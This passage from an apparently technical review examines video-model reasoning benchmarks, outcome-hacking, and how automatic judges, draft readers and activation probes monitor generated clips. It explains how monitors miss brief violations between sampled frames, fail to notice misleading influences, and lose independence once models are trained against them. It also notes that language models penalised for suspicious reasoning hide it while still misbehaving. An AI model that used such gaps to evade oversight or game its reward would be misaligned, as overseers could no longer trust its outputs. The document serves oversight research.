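A low score might also mean that the model generally fails to respond to changes in a scene. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the starting scene for nine open video models by deleting, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass, then compared the generated motion with a physics simulation. The models rarely produced the right change in motion, and they often disturbed motion that should have stayed the same. The maze test therefore needs a comparison in which the researcher moves the mouse to the right corridor in the first frame. If the mouse still heads for exit A, the model's failure to follow a middle frame is weak evidence about intermediate frames in particular.

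No published study appears to have run this test on a video generator. Xu and colleagues came closest when they replaced middle images. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, from October 2026, still calls for tests of whether an intermediate video changes the answer for the right reason.

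## Correct endings reached through invalid frames

The *V-ReasonBench* team found the clip in which a mouse reaches the cheese through solid walls while designing the benchmark, and it did not count towards any model's score. They also found a clip of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls. The balls finished in the right positions, but when the leftmost one was released, the whole row stayed still instead of passing the motion on.

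Such errors are hard to catch, so the team chose tasks, such as sudoku and arithmetic, in which a mistake along the way should also make the final frame wrong. They scored only that frame. A model passes a task if at least one of five clips ends correctly. Sora 2 had the highest average of the six models, at 43.9%. But this choice of tasks can't rule out invalid frames, because a wrong digit in a sudoku can still change into the right one before the clip ends.

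### VIPER and outcome-hacking

In *VIPER*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) call it outcome-hacking when a clip reaches a correct result through an invalid process. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat. For a pilot study, they picked 50 tasks from earlier benchmarks in which the process matters, such as maths problems, and generated one clip per task with each of two models. Veo 3.1 was right on 66% of tasks when judged by the last frame, but on only 30% when judged by the whole clip. Sora 2 fell from 70% to 24%. So 18 of Veo 3.1's 33 correct endings and 23 of Sora 2's 35 followed an invalid process. These shares may not hold for tasks where the process matters less.

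The full benchmark has 309 items in six domains. Its main measure is process-outcome consistency (POC), which combines outcome consistency (OC) and process consistency (PC):

OC@r = 1 if at least one sampled frame reaches the target, otherwise 0

PC@r = 1 if every sampled frame obeys the constraints, otherwise 0

POC@r = OC@r × PC@r

Here r is the number of frames sampled per second, normally one. The judge, GPT-5, also receives the task's constraints and a reference solution.

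The target only has to appear in one frame because video models produce clips of a fixed length and often keep changing the scene after completing the task. For example, a chess piece may deliver checkmate and then move again. As written, the constraints apply to each frame separately. If the mouse is on one side of a wall in one frame and on the other side in the next, neither frame violates a constraint. GPT-5 receives the frames together and may detect the jump, but the formula doesn't require it to.

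The table gives the main results in percent. The last column is the share of correct outcomes reached through an invalid process, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Target reached | Target reached by a valid process | Correct outcomes with an invalid process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 50 |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1 | 20.3 | 64 |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6 | 18.6 | 56 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 77 |
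| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 71 |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 71 |

Li and colleagues measure outcome-hacking as the difference between the first two columns. Veo 3.1 is the worst model by this measure, at 35.8 points, but it also reaches the target most often, so it has more chances to do so invalidly. Outcome-hacking makes up a larger share of Seedance 1.5's correct outcomes than of Veo 3.1's. The conference version, *Beyond the Last Frame* (Li, Gu and colleagues, ACL, July 2026), again reports that the best models score only about 20% on the combined measure.

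Sora 2 leads only because of its score on symbolic tasks, which ask for a written solution to a maths or knowledge problem. It scored 58.3% on these tasks, while no other model scored above 13.3%. These are also the tasks where a prompt rewriter could most easily have supplied the working. Without them, Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1 would lead with about 22% each, and Sora 2 would drop to 16%.

Some violations may occur because the prompt doesn't state every rule. When Li and colleagues added the constraints to Veo 3.1's prompts, its score on mazes, chess, sudoku and noughts and crosses rose from 20.0% to 31.3%. But its overall score rose only from 20.3% to 22.7%, so most failures have some other cause.

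### One clip, several scores

Other benchmarks also evaluate more than the ending, but they count errors differently. Suppose a toy car drives through one wall of a maze and then stops on the goal. A benchmark that checks only the last frame would give the clip full marks, while VIPER's rule would give it zero if the judge detected the crossing.

*MME-CoF-Pro*, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues, gives partial credit, so a clip with four of five required steps scores 80%. Without hints, Veo 3.1 and its faster version scored highest across the 303 samples, both at 55.9%. Kling 2.1 had the highest average for generation quality, 65.1%, but the lowest for reasoning, 13.8%.

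VGI-Bench, which He and colleagues released in August 2026, multiplies a score for completing the task by a score for following the rules. Completion counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The rule score comes from a checklist, on which an item violated x times earns 1/(x + 1). The maze checklist has five items, so if the judge counts the car's wall crossing once, against one item, the rule score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ½) / 5 = 0.9

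The clip then scores 0.9 if the judge considers the maze complete, or 0.45 if only partly complete. He and colleagues multiply the two scores because a nearly motionless clip breaks few rules but doesn't solve anything.

Seedance 2.0 scored highest on VGI-Bench, with 51.0 out of 100. Its success rate was 14.0% when He and colleagues counted a clip as a success only if it got full marks for both completing the task and following the rules. People solved 97.1% of the tasks, but they could draw or describe their solutions instead of producing a video.

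Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, take a different approach and ask questions about each clip. In one of their examples, a model receives a picture of an apple on a branch and has to show it falling. Some questions concern visible facts and details, while others concern the order of events and the mechanism behind them. The gap between outcome and process is

gap = (s_facts + s_details) / 2 − (s_order + s_mechanism) / 2

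where each s is the percentage of correct answers to one type of question. Averaged over five commercial models, one of them tested at two clip lengths, the four values were 47.2, 37.3, 28.1 and 33.7, which gives a gap of about 11.3 points.

This gap compares results on different questions, which may differ in difficulty. It doesn't show how many clips combined a correct ending with a wrong process, so it isn't a rate of outcome-hacking. Some of the factual questions may also concern the starting scene, which the model received as a picture. The benchmark's headline score combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the process questions. Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 39.8 out of 100 on a shared set of 80 of the 436 cases.

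These differences can affect a model's score more than its ability does. Veo 3.1 scored 20.3 on VIPER, 24.3 on V-ReasonBench, 32.0 on VGI-Bench and 55.9 on MME-CoF-Pro. The benchmarks also use different tasks and judges, and He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had solved and at least one had failed in a trial. The rise in the best score from 23.3 on VIPER to 51.0 on VGI-Bench therefore does not measure progress.

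### Does an invalid process make the trace unfaithful?

Li and colleagues interpret outcome-hacking as a problem of expression. They suggest that the models have the knowledge to reach the goal but struggle to "faithfully represent the reasoning process" in the frames. This would mean that the model had a valid solution and the clip showed it inaccurately, but the benchmark results don't establish either claim.

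A correct ending is good evidence that a model solved the problem only if the ending is hard to produce without solving it. In the mouse maze, a model can draw the mouse beside the cheese without having found a route. In a maths problem, the last frame has to contain the answer, but the errors in Sora 2's whiteboard working suggest that the answer need not come from the steps on screen.

The invalid frames may also accurately record the route the model settled on. In Frozen Lake, Wan2.2 settled early on a route through the water, and the finished clip showed that route even though it broke the rules.

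Validity and faithfulness can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid process** | The model works out a legal route step by step, and the frames show those steps. | The model settles the whole route at once, then shows the mouse pausing at each junction as if to choose. |
| **Invalid process** | The model settles on a route through a wall, and the clip shows it. | The model has computed a legal route, but the clip shows the mouse crossing a wall. |

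A clip can also be faithful in one respect but not another. For example, it may accurately reflect the route the model chose but not the order in which the model determined it.

Three of the four combinations of validity and faithfulness have at least partial evidence. Memento's chain of clips with running totals is the clearest case of valid and faithful working. If Wan 2.5's generator correctly copies the rewriter's solution to the park problem, its working is valid but unfaithful. The frames showing the elf in the lake are invalid but faithful about the route.

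Li and colleagues' interpretation requires the remaining combination, in which the model has a legal solution internally but shows an illegal one on screen. This is plausible because models sometimes fail to draw a solution even when they have it. In tests by He and colleagues, models often failed to show all of the intended solution even when the prompt stated it as explicitly as the researchers could manage. However, a solution given in the prompt differs from one the model has computed. To show that a clip differs from the model's own solution, researchers would need to find a legal route in the drafts or activations and show that it influenced the ending.

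The benchmarks can't distinguish a faithful trace from an unfaithful one because their judges see only the finished clips. Many violations may not come from the model's solution. Li and colleagues describe models that changed the background, added unrelated objects or wrote unreadable text. In one of He and colleagues' clips, a second car appeared in the maze while the first was still driving. The second car makes the process invalid but reveals little about how the model chose the route.

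Picture style also matters. When He and colleagues redrew some realistic scenes as line art while keeping the structure of the task, the models' ranking changed noticeably, and the abstract pictures more often led to incoherent scenes or broken rules. A violation in a line drawing may therefore come from the model's unfamiliarity with such drawings more than from a mistake about the puzzle.

Valid frames don't guarantee better problem-solving either. He et al. compared Wan2.2 with the fine-tuned VBVR-Wan2.2 on a knot-untying task. Fine-tuning raised the rule score from 0.02 to 0.34, but overall success hardly changed. They attribute the improvement to more controlled behaviour in the video. A developer who looked only at the rule score could mistake this for better reasoning about knots.

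### Checking a plan before someone follows it

Process validity is still useful when the clip is a plan that someone will carry out. Suppose a video shows a robot arm moving a glass through the edge of a shelf. If the robot follows that movement, the glass will hit the shelf. The overseer needs to know whether the plan is safe to follow, which doesn't require a faithful account of how the model produced it.

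An overseer who checked only the last frame would often miss an invalid process. On VIPER, 50% to 77% of the clips that reached the target did so through an invalid process, depending on the model.

Rejecting a clip also does little harm if the model can try again. With eight attempts per VIPER item, the chance of at least one valid and successful clip rose from 20.3% to 43.2% for Veo 3.1 and from 23.3% to 58.6% for Sora 2. An overseer can achieve these rates only if it recognises good clips as well as the benchmark's judge, which had a reference solution. A robot's overseer will usually have no reference solution for a new scene.

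The check also works only if the robot follows the plan in the video. If a different part of the system computes the robot's movements, the arm may hit the shelf even though the video shows it going around. The overseer then has to check the movements directly or confirm that they match the video.

Rules about movement also can't reveal what a plan is for. A robot could carry a bottle of cleaning fluid across a kitchen and pour it into a kettle without dropping anything or touching a wall, and every frame would pass a collision check. A language model's written reasoning might mention the purpose, but a silent clip shows only the pouring, so the overseer would need a rule about what may go into the kettle.

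## Reading finished frames automatically

A rule about what may go into the kettle is only useful if something checks the clip against it. People can't watch every clip a robot generates, so practical oversight needs an automatic reader. Most of the benchmarks already use a vision-language judge, a model that takes sampled frames and a question or checklist and returns a written verdict.

### From clip to verdict

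To judge a clip of, say, a toy car driving through a maze, VIPER gives GPT-5 one frame per second, the starting picture, the prompt, a short description of the type of task, the constraints and the reference solution. GPT-5 writes an analysis, then gives separate verdicts on the process and the goal. The clip passes only if both are positive.

Qi and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash check the required steps one by one. Wu and colleagues have a vision-language model answer set questions about the clip, then use a second call to a language model to compare those answers with the correct ones. They argue that judges that rate a clip in a single pass score plausible-looking videos too highly and miss errors in the process shown.

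In Wiedemer and colleagues' maze test, a program followed a red circle through the frames, so no judge was needed. A simple program of this kind finds the circle in every frame, joins each position to the next with a straight line, and rejects the clip if any line crosses a known wall. This catches a jump from one side of a wall to the other, even when each frame looks fine on its own. The check only works if the frames are closely spaced. At 24 frames per second, a car that covers two cells per second moves a twelfth of a cell between frames, so the straight line is close to its real path. At one frame per second, it moves two cells between frames, and the line may cut through a corner that the car drove around correctly.

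Such a tracker always gives the same verdict on the same clip and needs little compute to read every frame. But it requires a map of the walls and an object it can reliably find, and a video of an ordinary kitchen has neither. It also checks only what its programmer anticipated. If a second car appears in the maze, a tracker that follows the first may pass the clip, while a judge with a checklist can detect the extra car.

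### Violations between the sampled frames

A judge can't report what happens between the frames it receives. If a violation is visible for d seconds and the program samples r frames per second, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is

P = min(1, r × d)

This assumes the violation is equally likely to begin at any point between two samples. The table applies the formula to a car that spends 0.25 seconds inside a wall, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

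| Benchmark | Judge | Frames per second | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | GPT-5 | 1 | 25% |
| MME-CoF-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4 | 60% |
| WorldReasonBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 100% |
| VGI-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 4, then 8 in places | 100% |

Li and colleagues measured how much the sampling rate affects results in VIPER. The table gives the percentage of clips with a valid process and the percentage that reached the target.

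| Frames per second | Veo 3.1, valid process | Veo 3.1, target reached | Sora 2, valid process | Sora 2, target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 59.7 | 31.0 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 58.9 | 32.0 | 48.5 |

Veo 3.1's process score fell by half as the sampling rate rose from one frame every two seconds to two frames per second, so its score at the default rate is probably too high. But the judge rejected 66.3% of the clips even at the lowest rate. If each clip had contained a single violation lasting 0.25 seconds, a perfect judge would have caught only 12.5% of them at that rate. Most of the violations GPT-5 reported must therefore last much longer or happen repeatedly, as when an unwanted object appears and stays in the scene.

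The figures also show that GPT-5 is not a perfect judge. If the denser samples include all the frames of the sparser ones, adding frames should never lower the percentage of clips that reach the target, because one sampled frame showing it is enough. Adding frames should also never raise the process score. Yet the percentage fell for Veo 3.1, and Sora 2's process score rose from 31.0 to 32.0. These inconsistencies reach about three points. Veo 3.1's fall from 33.7 to 21.8 is much larger than that, but the further fall to 16.5 is less certain.

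Checking more frames also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of valid frames, independently, and one flag is enough to reject a clip. The judge will then reject 8% of valid eight-second clips at one frame per second and 28% at four. This could explain some of the drop in Veo 3.1's score.

### A closer look at suspicious moments

He and colleagues designed VGI-Bench's reader to find brief violations without sampling the whole clip densely. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first goes through the clip at four frames per second, in windows of ten frames that overlap by one. (One passage in the appendix gives two frames per second and windows of eight.) An eight-second clip gives 32 frames, or four windows. The judge comments on each window and lists any frames to inspect more closely. The program then samples the clip around those frames at eight frames per second,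 and the judge checks these samples against the same rules.

A final call receives all the comments but no pictures. It merges duplicate reports and counts the violations of each rule, so a car that stays inside a wall for a full second counts once even if two windows mention it. Touching a wall doesn't count, because the car has to pass through to the other side.

The denser set of frames helps only if something looks wrong in the first set, because otherwise the program never takes it. A crossing that lasts 0.1 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in the first set and an 80% chance in the denser one.

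He and colleagues also tell the judge not to invent events between frames. If the car is on one side of a wall in one frame and on the other side in the next, the judge should request a closer look instead of reporting a crossing. It may report a collision or a jump only if a sampled frame visibly shows an overlap, an impossible state or the object in two places at once. This precaution is sensible because the model might hallucinate events, but an object may jump without producing any such frame. The tracker, by contrast, infers the crossing from the two positions.

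### Agreement with people

The teams behind all four benchmarks compared automatic judges with people, but they measured different things.

In VIPER, GPT-5's verdicts generally matched those of human experts more than 90% of the time when it had the full set of instructions and constraints, and about 60% of the time without them, so giving it the rules clearly helps. The 90% is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues' text doesn't give the number of clips or raters, and because most clips fail. If people, like GPT-5, accept only about a fifth of Veo 3.1's clips, a judge that rejected every clip would agree with them about 80% of the time.

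VGI-Bench's validation is larger and better documented. Four annotators ranked sets of three clips, with two annotators per set. This gave more than 1,100 pairs with a preferred clip, after excluding pairs on which the two annotators contradicted each other. The judge's scores favoured the same clip in 73.2% of pairs. Removing the closer look lowered this to 69.5%, and removing the ten-frame windows lowered it to 68.3%. Agreement on a random pair would probably be lower than these figures because of the excluded disagreements.

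The choice of judge mattered much more than these refinements. He and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced Gemini 3 Flash with other models in a similar price range. The AUC, which measures how reliably the preferred clip gets the higher score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.803 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.690 for GPT-5-mini, 0.624 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.478 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A checklist that works with one model can be useless with another, so a developer who changes the judge has to validate the checklist again. Even with Gemini 3 Flash, the AUC fell to 0.731 on tasks that depend, as detecting a wall crossing does, on how things connect or contain each other.

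MME-CoF-Pro (Qi et al.) compares its reasoning score with the average score from ten human raters. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.61 for the reasoning score, 0.17 for a measure of how well the clip follows its instructions, and −0.41 for a measure based on the last frame. But these results come from only ten videos, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 runs from about zero to 0.9. Adding raters wouldn't narrow it much because the number of videos would stay the same.

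Wu and colleagues used ratings by 15 trained annotators to compare about 6,000 pairs of clips, far more pairs than He and colleagues collected. They test several judges on these pairs, but the ratings reflect visual appeal as well as reasoning, so a judge can agree with the annotators without spotting an invalid process.

A developer can't tell from any of these figures what share of invalid clips the judge catches and what share of valid ones it rejects, the two rates needed to calculate a monitor's g-mean². These rates matter a great deal when an overseer rejects clips and tries again. Suppose 20 of 100 clips are valid and the judge accepts them all, but misses a quarter of the 80 invalid ones. Half of the 40 clips it accepts will then be invalid.

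### Judges that miss the order of events

A judge can also receive the right frames and misread them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IsoVRBench* by changing one property of a generated video at a time. In one of their eight tests, they cut a clip into six segments and rearranged them so that no segment stayed in its original place. Every frame is still there, but the events happen in the wrong order, so a judge should score the original higher.

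Human raters preferred the original in every pair they saw. The best of nine video reward models, which developers train to score generated clips, preferred it in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs, and six of the nine did no better than chance. General-purpose judges had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 preferred the original in 58.9% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 57.1%. Yet GPT-4.1 chose the better clip 85.5% of the time when the worse one came from a smaller video model, so it could tell good footage from bad.

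Denser sampling didn't solve this. With shuffled segments, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 6.6 points as it received more frames, and only one reward model improved substantially, to 66.1%. In a related test, where the team held frames still to make the motion stutter, GPT-4.1 improved by 18.9 points between four frames and its best frame count. The sampling formula assumes that a single frame can show a violation, but no single frame can show that a car reached the goal before leaving the start.

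However, these judges gave general scores instead of working through a checklist. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a direct question about the order of events might produce better answers. Two small reward models trained on pairs of this kind reached 84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts, so the weakness is not inherent in automatic readers.

IsoVRBench also reports that, in existing collections of human preferences, knowing only which two generators made the clips is enough to predict between 74.1% and 78.2% of people's choices. A judge can therefore agree with people by recognising the better generator, without following what happens in the video. The sets of clips in VGI-Bench's validation also came from different generators, so its 73.2% agreement with people may partly reflect this. A stricter test would use valid and invalid clips from the same generator.

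### What pictures leave out

Even a perfect reader can only report what is in the frames. Frames show where things are and how they move, but there is no standard way to depict a reason, a condition, a negation or an intention.

A language model can write "turn left, because the right corridor is a dead end". If a video model shows the car turning left without ever entering the right corridor, a viewer can't tell whether the model ruled that corridor out or never considered it. "Turn left unless the gate is open" is even harder to show, because it would take one clip for each case and some way to indicate that the clips are alternatives rather than consecutive events.

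People solve this problem in drawings with conventions such as arrows, crosses and thought bubbles. Memento's handwritten-style notes show that a video model can learn conventions for a particular task, but ordinary models don't use them reliably. When Qi and colleagues drew arrows on the starting picture to show where something should move, models sometimes treated the arrow as part of the scene, and in one clip it turned into a curved trail. So a reader that finds an arrow in a generated clip can't assume it stands for a direction. A model could write its reasons into the frames as words, but Li and colleagues found that most models in VIPER struggled to produce readable text.

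Written reasoning can express all of these things, but it doesn't always reveal what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell if a model had relied on a picture or on text. They used geometry problems that appeared entirely in the picture and added a misleading written hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen option B. They kept only problems that the model usually solved without the hint, and sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without to measure how much it changed the model's choice.

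One monitor was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Another, which was not told about hints, judged whether the model had relied mainly on the picture or on text. The results depended on the model's training.

Models without special training in reasoning wrote short traces that rarely mentioned the hint but often didn't fit the picture or the answer. In one case, the model calculated an angle of 55°, which was not an option, then chose 90°, the option in the hint. The monitor checking for a hint found no mention of one and concluded that the model had ignored it. The monitor not told about hints detected the mismatch and correctly doubted that the answer came from the picture.

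Models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often, so a monitor set up to look for it could detect it more easily. But their traces were long and fluent, and a monitor not set up to look for the hint often misclassified them as genuine reasoning about the picture. A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, did about equally well in a limited check. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out that a real overseer usually doesn't know in advance what misleading influence to look for.

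This problem is harder for a video monitor. If a car drives smoothly along the correct route, the frames may look the same whether the model found the route in the picture or copied it from a rewritten prompt. Fluent text can also hide copying, but the model might mention the prompt in it, whereas the clip contains no sentence where that could happen. Frames are better suited to checking visible facts, such as whether the car crossed a wall.

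### When the judge becomes the reward

Developers can also use a judge to train the video model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several clips for the same prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes clips like the high-scoring ones more likely. IsoVRBench stresses that the model then improves only in ways the judge can detect. If the judge ignores the order of events, two clips that differ only in that order will get about the same score.

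Training a video model against the judge can also make the judge less useful as a monitor. Suppose 40 of 100 clips contain a wall crossing and the judge catches 30 of them. After training, the judge flags only two clips. The model may have almost stopped producing wall crossings, or it may still produce them in 20 clips, with 18 too brief for the judge to detect. The judge's score is the same in both cases, so it can't serve as an independent check. The second outcome requires no intent to deceive, because training rewards any change that raises the score.

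Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan2.2 in this way with three different reward models. VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences, raised the generator's score on VBench-2.0, a general video benchmark, from 47.3 to 49.0. A reward model trained only on the artificially altered pairs raised it to 49.8, and one trained on both raised it to 51.5. However, when people compared clips from the three trained generators, they preferred the one that scored 49.8 by a small margin, choosing it in 55.4% of its comparisons, against 51.2% for the one that scored 51.5.

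The experiment shows that the choice of reward model changes what the generator learns, but it doesn't show a generator exploiting a judge's blind spot. Liu and colleagues' cropping model comes closer to showing that, since it at first learned to satisfy its judge with very large crops. Researchers have found that penalising suspicious written reasoning in a language model can teach the model to leave that reasoning out while it continues to misbehave.

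Wu and colleagues intend their overall quality score for training reward models as well as for ranking generators, but training on it could favour invalid clips. The score weights reasoning at 0.4, consistency over time at 0.3 and visual appeal at 0.3, with each rated from 1 to 5. An attractive clip in which the car drives through a wall might get ratings of 2, 4 and 5, for a total of 3.5, while a plain but valid clip rated 4, 3 and 2 would total 3.1.

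A developer who trains against a judge therefore needs another reader that was not used in training. For a maze, this could be a tracker that reads every frame. For realistic scenes, people could check a random sample of the clips the judge accepted. A second vision-language judge is a weaker safeguard because both judges may make the same mistakes, as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B did with shuffled clips.

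## Reading partly denoised video and internal activations

All the readers described so far use the finished clip. A developer who runs the model can look earlier by decoding the model's estimate of the clean video at each denoising step. When a model denoises all frames together, this series of estimates is a better candidate for a reasoning trace than the frames, because it follows the order of the computation and can show competing routes that later disappear. It is still an indirect record, since the network never receives the decoded estimates. Two faint routes in an estimate may also be an average of possible outcomes rather than a sign that the model is comparing them.

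### Early Planning Beam Search

Newman and colleagues read these drafts to save computing time. Since Wan2.2 settles on a route through a small maze within a few steps, most of the computation on a failed clip goes into refining a bad route. Their method, Early Planning Beam Search, starts many clips from different random noise and denoises each for five of the usual 40 steps. It then decodes the clean estimates, scores the routes they show and finishes only the best one or two clips.

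If a draft takes τ passes through the network and a full clip takes T, then N drafts cost Nτ passes and finishing K of them costs another K(T − τ). A budget of B passes therefore allows

N = (B − KT) / τ + K

With B = 400, T = 40, τ = 5 and K = 1, this gives 360/5 + 1 = 73 candidates, compared with 10 if every clip runs to the end. The real gain is somewhat smaller because decoding also takes time. On the team's hardware, a draft took 1.2 minutes including decoding and scoring, finishing it took another 6.9 minutes, and an ordinary clip took 8.1 minutes. Ten ordinary clips therefore take about as long as drafting 60 candidates and finishing one.

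A program called the verifier scores the drafts. It compares each frame with the starting picture, treats the largest changed region as the elf, and works out which cell the elf is in. The score is

c = 1 − d(end, gift) / d(start, gift) − 0.5 λ

where d is the distance in cells, counted along rows and columns, and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is on a lake tile. A legal route that reaches the gift scores 1. The table shows how well this worked for Wan2.2. The first three rows are percentages.

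| | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a random seed | 40.7 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Mazes solved by the verifier's top two choices | 90.7 | 41.0 | 21.4 | 9.9 |
| Mazes solved by any candidate | 92.0 | 51.3 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Area under the curve | 0.901 | 0.855 | 0.953 | 0.939 |

A draft at this stage predicts the outcome well. The area under the curve (the chance that a draft of a successful clip scores higher than a draft of a failed one) is high for every maze size. The verifier still missed about a fifth of the 6 × 6 mazes for which a solution was available. It missed few of the largest mazes, but a solution was rarely available for those.

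### Rejecting a draft

These results show that a program can detect a bad plan after an eighth of the denoising and stop generating the clip before anyone uses it. But Early Planning Beam Search ranks drafts instead of rejecting them, so it finishes the top-ranked draft even if every draft breaks the rules.

Its score also lets progress offset rule-breaking. Suppose the elf starts six cells from the gift. If it reaches the gift but spends a fifth of the frames on lake tiles, the draft scores 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. A draft where it stays on dry land but stops one cell short scores only 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. This is reasonable for a search, since a complete legal route beats both, but an overseer should reject any draft where the elf crosses a lake.

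Two things also made the verifier's task easier. Like the tracker that reads finished mazes, it relied on a map, which gave the positions of the elf, the gift and every lake, and it had to follow only one figure. Even a perfect verifier could use the draft only to identify which route the model favours, and could not explain why the model favours it.

### Readers that don't know the rules

*Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* replaces the rules with a vote. The team ran MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter video model, ten times on each problem and compared the answers. Reading the answers from the model's estimate of the clean video at step 20 of 49 gave nearly the same results as reading them from the finished clips, and cut the time per clip from 164 to 78 seconds.

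In one task, the model had to mark a described object, or leave the picture unchanged if the object was absent. Single clips were right 48.4% of the time, while the vote across clips was right 98.7% of the time, mainly because false markers landed in different places. Agreement was also informative in mazes, where a route that appeared in at least four of the ten clips was valid 90.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a route that appeared in only one.

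A vote can't catch an error that most seeds share. When MiniMax-H3 had to colour in an object, a pixel that all ten clips coloured belonged to the object only 64.6% of the time. In the mazes where Newman and colleagues put the gift just behind a lake tile, so few clips took the legal detour that a vote could easily favour the illegal shortcut. But replacing the vote with a general-purpose judge didn't help. When Qwen3-VL-8B picked the best of ten maze clips, its choices were valid 53.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a single clip.

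The same team also used agreement as a training reward, scoring drafts at step 20. This raised the share of valid maze clips to 95.6%. Like a judge's verdicts, however, the drafts are no longer an independent check once training rewards them.

Decoding every draft is slow. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decoder of CogVideoX-5B, an open video model, takes about four seconds per draft, roughly as long as a denoising step. The team replaced it with a tiny converter that produces a rough preview in 19.7 milliseconds. A general scorer then takes another 19.5 milliseconds to measure how well the preview matches the prompt. On average, the system reached a decision by step 11 of 50 for CogVideoX and step 10 for Wan2.1. When the team let the flagged clips finish, most matched their prompts poorly.

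Faster checks can miss errors. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer misses subtle failures, such as small errors in motion. The preview also has only as many frames as the compressed video, which in Wan is one for every four finished frames, so it may not show a brief wall crossing.

Safety filters use similar methods to detect forbidden content. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the intermediate outputs of three open video models that are now well out of date, and detected unsafe clips with 91% to 99% accuracy. For image generators, *InGuard* (2026) stops generation when a latent looks risky. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small probe to predict a nudity score directly from the estimated clean latent, so the latent doesn't have to be decoded during training.

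All of these readers detect only what a clip is going to show, not its purpose.

### Probes inside video generators

The drafts also leave out everything that happens within a denoising step. If a model chooses a route in five steps, a reader sees at most five drafts of that decision, while dozens of layers process the video between one draft and the next. Probes read the activations of those layers.

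Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tried this on small versions of three open video generators: Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. They used test videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanish. To get activations for each video, they ran the generator backwards in 100 steps, from the clean clip to the noise that would have produced it. They then trained linear probes on these activations to separate possible events from impossible ones.

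Halfway through denoising, probes on the Wan model's activations were right 81.3% of the time, averaged over its layers and both sets of test videos. Probes on the compressed videos did no better than chance, so the transformer had made the information readable. At nearly every noise level, probes on each model's best layer were right at least 76% of the time. A probe could therefore work early in generation, when a decoded draft is still blurry.

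However, the team supplied the videos. The network registered an impossible event in a clip it was given, which doesn't show that it would register an error in a clip it was generating. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) comes closer to monitoring, because it scores a video model's activations during generation and drops the least plausible candidates. Each check uses about 5% of the total denoising.

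A readable signal may also have little to do with how the model produces the clip. In Wan, plausibility was most readable at layer 22 of 30, but adding noise did the most damage in the first nine layers. The probe can still be a useful monitor, but showing that it reads the model's reasoning would require an intervention, such as Wang and colleagues' layer-swapping test.

### Pictures of hidden concepts

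A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, November 2026) introduced a more open-ended method called V-Lens. It works on unified models, which handle both text and images in one network, and uses the model's own image generator to draw what a hidden state represents.

For example, a model can correctly answer "Africa" when someone asks on which continent the biggest land animal lives, without ever writing "elephant". V-Lens takes the hidden state h at the word "animal" from some layer ℓ and adapts it to a later or earlier layer R:

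x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖

Here μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average states at the two layers, D adjusts each coordinate to its usual spread at layer R, and s_R is the typical distance from the average at layer R. The result v replaces the state of the word "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing", and the model draws an elephant. This method doesn't require training a decoder.

Braun and colleagues tested six unified models. One test used 16 questions like the one about the elephant and counted only those a model answered correctly without naming the object. For each of the five models in this test, V-Lens drew the right object at least two thirds of the time from the model's internal state at the last word of the object's description. Methods that translate the same states into words ranked the object among their ten most likely words in at most four questions per model. On a second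 set of questions, V-Lens found the object 33% of the time on average across three models, compared with 3% when it drew the word without its context.

In the most suggestive example for oversight, the researchers asked a model called Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while it copied an unrelated sentence. The model's internal state at the word "the" in the copy produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts, and in none when they asked it to think about a rose. Nothing in the written output indicated which object the model had been asked to think about.

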